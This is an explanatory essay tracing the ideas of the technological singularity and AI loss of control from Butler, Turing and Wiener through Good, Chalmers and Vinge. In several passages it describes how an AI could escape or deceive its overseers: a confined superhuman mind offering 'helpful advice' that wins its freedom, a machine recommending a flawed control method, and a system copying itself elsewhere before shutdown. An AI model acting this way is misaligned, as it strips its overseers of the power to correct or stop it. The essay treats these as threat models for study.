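# The technological singularity and loss of control: where the ideas came from and why experts disagree

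## What the singularity and loss of control mean, and who wrote of them before 1965

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. In the usual story, machines that can do AI research build better machines, which are better still at the research, until people can no longer follow or steer what is happening. The story ends in loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, possibly for good. Either the singularity or loss of control could happen without the other. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described the loop of machines building better machines, but writers had been worrying that machines would take over since a century earlier.

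### The vocabulary

"Singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. One example is the curve 1/(t* − t), where t is today's date and t* is a fixed future date. Each time the remaining wait halves, the height doubles, so the doublings come ever faster and infinitely many of them fit in before t*. An exponential curve doubles at regular intervals and never reaches infinity. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the first kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. That date has passed without the population becoming infinite. Some people model AI progress with such curves too, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity; they expect the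 curve to fit for a while and then break down.

Outside mathematics, people use "singularity" much more loosely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", a remark quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The event horizon is the edge of a black hole, past which nothing comes back. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense, which covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He placed the core sense, the intelligence explosion, between the two. This is Good's term for the runaway process that follows when machines design better machines, which design better ones still.

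Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), divided thinkers about the singularity into three groups by what they predict. Some extrapolate past trends smoothly and put dates on future inventions. Others, following the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, hold that nobody can foresee what a mind cleverer than their own will do. Good's followers expect a feedback loop that makes progress faster than past trends suggest. The three views support each other in mild form but conflict in strong form. For example, someone who predicts the technology of 2099 from today's trend in computer chips cannot also believe that everything after superhuman AI is unforeseeable.

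A speed explosion differs from an intelligence explosion, though the two would work well together. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of research, and AI systems as good as human researchers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent because the researchers can get faster without becoming more intelligent.

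Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Ord uses the term far more widely than the phrase suggests, not just for a program rewriting its own code but for anything from human researchers with a little AI help to a laboratory with no humans left in it. He includes loops that only multiply the pace of progress or quickly fizzle out. A modest example is an AI system that finds a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that AI training uses constantly. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an explosion, and to some extent it already does. The idea was theoretical for half a century. By late 2026 several start-ups existed to pursue it, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists Recursive and Ricursive among them.

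Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A system that could do the jobs of both a bookkeeper and a patent lawyer would be on the way to AGI, but a program that only plays chess is not, however well it plays. Definitions vary enough that a forecast of AGI means little until the forecaster states one. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers required it to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

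Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who both answer 10% may still disagree considerably if one means extinction within ten years and the other means any permanent catastrophe at any time in the future.

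Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a simple example of failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it was trying to reach a place instead of collecting the coin as its trainers had wanted.

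Loss of control is the hardest of these terms to define. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared the definitions in laws and research papers and found no agreement, even between the two with the broadest backing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report has a stricter definition. In its 2026 wording, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If a trading program ignored its stop command for an afternoon until an engineer unplugged it, that would arguably meet the European definition but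 clearly not the stricter one. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", the mildest of their three degrees. The next is "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. The most severe is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

People can also lose control in two ways, both of which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes. They may hand it over, as a ministry would if it let an AI system run the benefits office until no official remembered how to do the job. Or the system may work against them, for instance by copying itself to another server before a shutdown. Losing control of an AI system does not by itself mean losing control of the world, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers often assume the first leads to the second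 without explaining how.

### Three claims that often arrive as one

People who argue about the singularity often conflate three claims: that machines will surpass people, that the transition will be fast, and that people will lose control of it. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

A person can expect machines to surpass people without expecting it to happen alarmingly fast or people to lose control. If machines overtook people field by field over two hundred years, for example, laws, professions and safety methods would have time to adjust at every step, and people might stay in charge throughout.

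Fast progress doesn't require superhuman minds either. Ord observes that some recent models of an "intelligence explosion" describe AI labour getting cheaper to run. A company with a fixed stock of chips might go from a thousand artificial researchers to a million, each no better than a competent human one. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Research could move very fast while all million systems still did what their operators told them.

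Even a slow and rather unintelligent system can escape human control if people depend on it too heavily to switch it off, or can't tell in time what it is doing. A runaway trading program, for example, is not very intelligent.

The claims do support each other, which is presumably why they are often made together. Machines better than people at research would speed research up, and faster research would leave less time to correct mistakes. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to accelerate new capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation, and to give a single misaligned system a chance to corrupt all its successors. But each of these arguments needs its own evidence, and someone can think superintelligence likely and still reject the argument that it would lead to catastrophe.

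### Butler, Turing, von Neumann and Wiener

Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Butler signed "Cellarius". The letter applies natural selection to machinery. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best, so machines are selected for usefulness to people, much as animals are selected for survival. In this account, the pocket watch descends from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth and answered that people were building it by giving machines more and more power to regulate their own working.

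Butler wrote that man would then be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought man might live fairly comfortably, since machines would need people to feed, mend and breed them. But he then reverses his position and demands "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. Some of the letter is plainly a joke, such as a passage on the courtship of steam engines. But its account of how people become subject to machines is worth taking seriously because it involves no revolt. People lose control by tending machines they cannot do without, which is close to the handing-over of control in the *Singapore Consensus*. Butler expected this to take ages, though, and while he noticed that machines already helped to make machines, he left the work of improving them to humans.

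The mathematician Alan Turing laid much of the groundwork for computer science. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, Turing (1951) argued that a machine able to think at all might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

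Turing went further in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, and he referred listeners to *Erewhon*, Butler's 1872 novel, which developed the ideas in his letter. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that the machines in the novel never take control. Scholars still disagree about how far Turing was joking. At face value, the passage contains all three claims but little about the mechanism. Turing described machines improving through conversation but not designing their successors, and he did not explain how they would take control.

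The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and computing pioneer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

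People have drawn a great deal from that sentence, though it is weak evidence. It is Ulam's paraphrase, from memory, and it doesn't make clear which speaker used the word "singularity". In a letter sent with the first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the draft hastily to meet a deadline. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function varies so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That would be a good image for an unpredictable future, but Ulam doesn't mention whether anyone intended it.

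The larger gap is in the subject matter. The remark Ulam recorded is about the speed of change in technology and ways of living in general. It doesn't mention superhuman minds, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata towards the end of his life and must have been thinking about intelligent machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in view, whereas Vinge himself saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

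Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), addressed loss of control in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy based on past games. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

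Such a machine can be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it is no cleverer. It may finish before its owners understand what it is doing. Wiener compared them to a patient who cannot stand because he gets no signal from his muscles, though the muscles are sound. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points but lose the country if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener also retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

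This is the alignment problem, which Wiener described decades before the field had that name. The *International AI Safety Report* now lists the same fault as "goal misspecification", meaning that the goal people give a system only imperfectly represents the one they have in mind. However, Wiener did not predict runaway self-improvement. He saw no fixed limit to what machines might do, but he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. The machines he described learn to play games better, but they do not build better machines.

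So the loop is missing from all four. The idea may have appeared in fiction before it appeared in science. Chalmers points to "The Last Evolution", a story John Campbell published in 1932. Good made it into an argument in 1965, and people have disagreed about it ever since. AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Present-day opinion falls roughly into three positions. Some people think superhuman AI would probably, or quite possibly, end in catastrophe. Others think it is coming and can go well if people manage its arrival competently. Sceptics doubt the explosion, the catastrophe, or both.

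## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a Cambridge mathematician and strong chess player, spent much of the Second World War as Alan Turing's chief statistician. Britain's chess champion, Hugh Alexander, recruited him to Bletchley Park, where the British broke German codes. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat writes that Good and Turing played chess at Bletchley and talked about intelligent machines. Good also worked on Colossus, one of the first electronic computers.

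*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) covers the intelligence explosion in one paragraph near the start. Most of this long paper is a theory of how the brain stores meanings and recalls memories. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that the brain represents a concept by a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that fire together. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that several assemblies can share and that stay active for a while after the full assembly has stopped, which helps one thought lead to related ones.

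Good thought the brain works with meanings because it saves storage. If every fact can be worded in a hundred ways, linking two facts by their wordings takes 10,000 entries, while linking them by their meanings takes one. He expected a machine to need to save storage in the same way. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be a vast artificial neural network with many units working at once, that it would handle ordinary language easily, and that people would teach it by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. He also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Apart from the transmitters, his description is fairly close to today's language models.

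Good had the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates it to a report Good wrote for IBM in 1959, and Good's own references go back further, to a book review he published in 1951.

### The argument step by step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Later writers call such a machine a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine would surpass people at it and could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it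 under control".

The first round of self-improvement almost follows from Good's definition. A machine that designs better than any human can design something better than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, it can design something better than itself, unless nothing better is possible. The definition doesn't guarantee later rounds, because it compares the machine with people, not with its own successors. For the process to run away, each gain in intelligence has to make the next machine a significantly better designer, which Good took for granted.

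Good did answer two other objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. The second came from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

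Good did not derive that factor of two, but his other remarks show where it came from. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, but getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. In 1965 he similarly expected that reaching the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle. If the range from dull to brilliant humans is small compared with the progress needed to reach it, a project that gets that far will soon surpass human intelligence.

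The 1962 essay is also more cautious than the famous paragraph. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, which is much weaker than the famous paragraph's "unquestionably".

### Survival, cost and date

The 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good did little to defend this. He wrote that such machines would cause social problems but might solve them, along with the problems that microbes and men had already caused. He also wrote that they would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat thinks that Good had the nuclear arms race in mind, among other dangers, and that the wartime computers had shown him a machine could help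 save a country. This is plausible, since Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

Good was half joking when he put a value on an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". Simulating every neuron in a human brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, but he doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, before seeing the machine work. A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to recover that sum on average.

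That sum holds only if the machine benefits people. Good noted that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Since a megakeynes could be a gain or a loss, its size is as much a reason for caution as for haste.

In his conclusions, which he described as mainly opinions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, though no one did. In 1962 he had guessed that it would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". In the 1965 paper he expected people and computers working closely together to do the best intellectual work until such a machine was built, and he expected their feats by about 1980 to attract large grants for the next stage.

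### Chalmers's premises

Good's paragraph is so compressed that it is hard to see where to disagree with it. David Chalmers tried to fix this, first in a talk in 2009 and then in his 2010 paper. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for superintelligence. The argument in Chalmers then runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
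2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision by people or machines not to go ahead.

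The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard an early version of the talk, complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers would not define his three grades of AI and had attached "absent defeaters" to every step. The paper does define the grades, and it answers most of the second complaint by restricting what counts as a defeater. Chalmers acknowledged that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if defeaters included anything that might prevent a singularity. He counts only obstacles to using an ability, so if the machines turn out to be unable to design better ones, that is a reason to think premise 3 false rather than a defeater. The conclusion is still not a forecast that superintelligence will arrive, since it is consistent with a successful ban on the research.

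Chalmers defended premise 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. Premise 2 depends on whether improving the method that produces AI would make the AI more intelligent. Ordinary reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and copying a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer. Computer programs and learning algorithms, however, can usually be improved.

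Premise 3 is Good's loop, and the argument depends on it most. Chalmers took the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator as a standard step. If every machine can build a successor at least one such step above itself, enough generations will reach AI++. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving but level off about 21% above where they started. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains, Chalmers replied that his steps have a fixed minimum size by definition. His reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

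Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and listed ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish as in the example, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He also pointed out that the argument would still work if the thesis held for only one line of machines, through perhaps a hundred generations.

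Chalmers offered little evidence that any such line exists. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) notes that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, by observing that small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed. A journal symposium drew 26 responses to his paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on this assumption, which he thought might decide the matter.

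A teacher in one of his audiences, at Berkeley, gave the best illustration of the difficulty. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains eventually set a limit. Chalmers allowed that machine design may differ from teaching in these respects. But the two arguments have the same form, so the difference has to come from facts about machines.

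Some people also doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers thought the argument could work without that assumption. It requires only an ability that increases along with the ability to create systems that have it, and programming is a natural candidate. Other abilities would also explode, but only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. He found this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

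### The proviso

Chalmers's four lines don't address whether people could control the result. Good's paragraph addresses this only in the condition about docility, which readers have often not seen. Barrat observes that people who quote the passage almost always leave the condition out. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, and Good himself omitted it when he repeated, in the conclusions of the same paper, that the machine would be the last invention man need make.

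Good's condition leaves the control problem unsolved because it relies on the machine to tell its makers how to keep it under control. This is consistent with his definition, since controlling a mind far cleverer than one's own is an intellectual task, and the machine would be better at it than its makers. But they would have to trust its answer. A machine that did not want to be controlled could recommend a flawed method, and people would have difficulty finding the flaw. So the machine has to be docile before it gives any advice, and its makers need some other way to make it docile and to know that they have succeeded.

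The docility also has to last, because a docile first machine is not much protection if its successors are not docile. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good had thought about this, though not at length. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted machines to be "properly 'motivated'". To the objection that machines have no feelings to motivate them, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. He did not explain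 how to give a machine an aim that it would keep. Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

### Good's later change of mind

In 1998 the computer society of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. After he died in 2009, his former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who printed part of it. In the note Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, about the survival of man, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

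The evidence is a few sentences from an unpublished note, and "suspects" is a guarded word. In the lines Barrat printed, Good had given up hope that the intelligence explosion would end well, but he withdrew nothing about machines designing better machines. He had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965 as possible outcomes. The lines therefore don't fully support Barrat's description of a U-turn, or Pendleton's claim to him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

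Good's view of rivalry between countries had changed most. In 1962 he had imagined the first two machines, one American and one Russian, holding a summit conference by satellite. He supposed they would decide to merge into a single machine, and he called this a possible route to world government.

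## Vinge's Singularity, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He came to the singularity through a problem in his fiction, which was that an author can't convincingly write the thoughts of a character far cleverer than the author. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", in which a link to a computer makes a chimpanzee highly intelligent. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get such a link. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried a similar story. In a passage reproduced in *Vinge law*, he recalls that the editor John Campbell rejected the story in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

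Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and he wrote about 900 words on the idea for the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists that column as the earliest use it has found. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He thought this already troubled science fiction writers, because anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

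Vinge dates the column to 1983 in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, where he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* incorrectly dates it to January 1993.

The novelist's problem is only weak evidence about the future, because a novelist has to invent people, conversations and daily life, while a forecaster can be useful with much less detail. But the problem explains why Vinge so strongly emphasized unpredictability, which Good had barely mentioned.

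### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that was "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. People and computers might become so closely linked that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence that one would succeed. But all except the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, so if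 hardware stalled, they would probably stall together.

Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Predicting a date from a hardware trend requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and experts disagreed enormously about that. Vinge described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority of attendees thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed,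 which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, a thousandfold increase takes about twenty years. A ten-billionfold increase takes about sixty-six, which would put parity near 2058, well outside Vinge's window. He also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

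Vinge accepted Good's loop and supported it with an analogy to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such simulations even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. The analogy gives some reason to expect another speed-up, but it rests on a single precedent and doesn't show how large the next one would be.

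Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work before the singularity, until true technological unemployment arrived. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace in about eighteen months instead of decades, although he admitted that this impression might just come from losing his imagination with age. He thought the singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

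### Why he thought control would fail

Good had hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Vinge replied that it would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He then considered and rejected three ways of staying safe.

Vinge argued that a ban would fail because of competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is less obvious than he made it sound, because getting there first is an advantage only to someone who expects to control the result, and a government that truly feared losing control would have less reason to race. His argument is strongest if governments underestimate the danger or trust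 their rivals even less than the machine.

Eric Drexler, who had written about the far limits of technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), proposed confining superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and allow only limited contact with the outside. In about five minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner would have the equivalent of ten years to compose a message. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

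The masters in this story can take as long as they like over a message, or ignore it, an advantage that Vinge passed over. But people would build such a machine for its advice, and they would lose much of the benefit if they never acted on it. Acting on it would raise the same problem of trust as Good's proviso. Vinge also assumed that the prisoner would want to get out, which is a separate claim about the machine's goals.

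That leaves rules built into the machine itself, like the laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous model. He offered no evidence of how much ability would be lost, and if the loss were small, buyers might well prefer the safe machine. The arguments against rules and against a ban both depend on competition, so an agreement that all competitors actually followed would weaken both.

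If all three failed, Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Humans might go extinct, but he wasn't sure that was the most frightening possibility. The new minds might use human-level intelligences as components, and these might be so single-mindedly dedicated to a task that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He hoped for something kinder and recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He couldn't find where Good had written it, and most of his friends didn't believe in it.

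Vinge still didn't think people were helpless. He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche and has some choice about how it starts, but may not know which nudge is right.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the house is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. He doubted it would, unless the mind was also rewired. Chalmers later drew a similar line between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion.

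Vinge's argument against confinement holds even for the weak form, but his claims about how strange the future would be depend on the strong form. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with fast human minds. He expected strongly superhuman beings to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. He thought ordinary ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they are based on separate minds that stay the same.

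Even an excellent outcome would be strange. An immortal mind would have to keep growing to stay interesting, because otherwise it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But as it grew, it might lose most of its fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean making people more intelligent with computers and networks instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought it had already begun and that most of the people developing it had not noticed. He wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He also thought amplifying human intelligence was likely to be easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain.

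Many of his suggested projects were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers. He also wanted software that made groups of people more effective than their members, and network access for people away from their desks. Other projects involved the nervous system. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. He thought it might work better to connect an animal as an embryo, while its brain was still forming.

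Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove a clearly safer way to reach the singularity, since people would take part in it themselves. By the end of the essay he was sure only that it could give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human.

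### The 1998 debate

Vinge sometimes stated his claim about unpredictability very strongly. According to a record kept by Elon University, he told Wired in 1995 that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to examine the idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists 34 people he invited to comment, including Good. Good did not comment, but thirteen others did, and Vinge replied to each of them. Two weeks of open discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for transforming human life through technology.

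In Vinge's experience, people usually doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. These commentators mostly objected instead to the word "unknowable". Hanson argued that a creature with human-level intelligence could understand higher minds at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He also complained that the word had stopped many clever people from thinking about what might follow.

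Hal Finney replied to the comparison between people and insects in the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, and this crude model of humans works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and fleas have long thrived on humans. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding most of their thoughts. In chess, someone who can't guess a strong program's next move can still predict that it will win.

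Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" in reply. He reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and that progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He added that nothing had to become infinite. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to think a milder picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person's and draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

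This weaker claim seems right, and Vinge's essay depends on it. If we could know nothing about what follows the singularity, we would have no reason to prefer one way of starting it to another.

Hanson accepted the milder claim and turned to timing. In *Singularity*, posted on 7 September 1998, he observed that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world if they had a billion years to arrive. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years of that. He supported this with an analogy to evolution, which Hanson read as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson objected that human progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much effect on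 the rate of progress.

Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold before they mattered, and that they still supplied too little of the world's thinking to show an effect. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the history Hanson cited couldn't settle the question. Hanson pointed out that even if computers came to do most of the world's thinking and kept improving at their usual rate, their power would double only about every two years. He doubted this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

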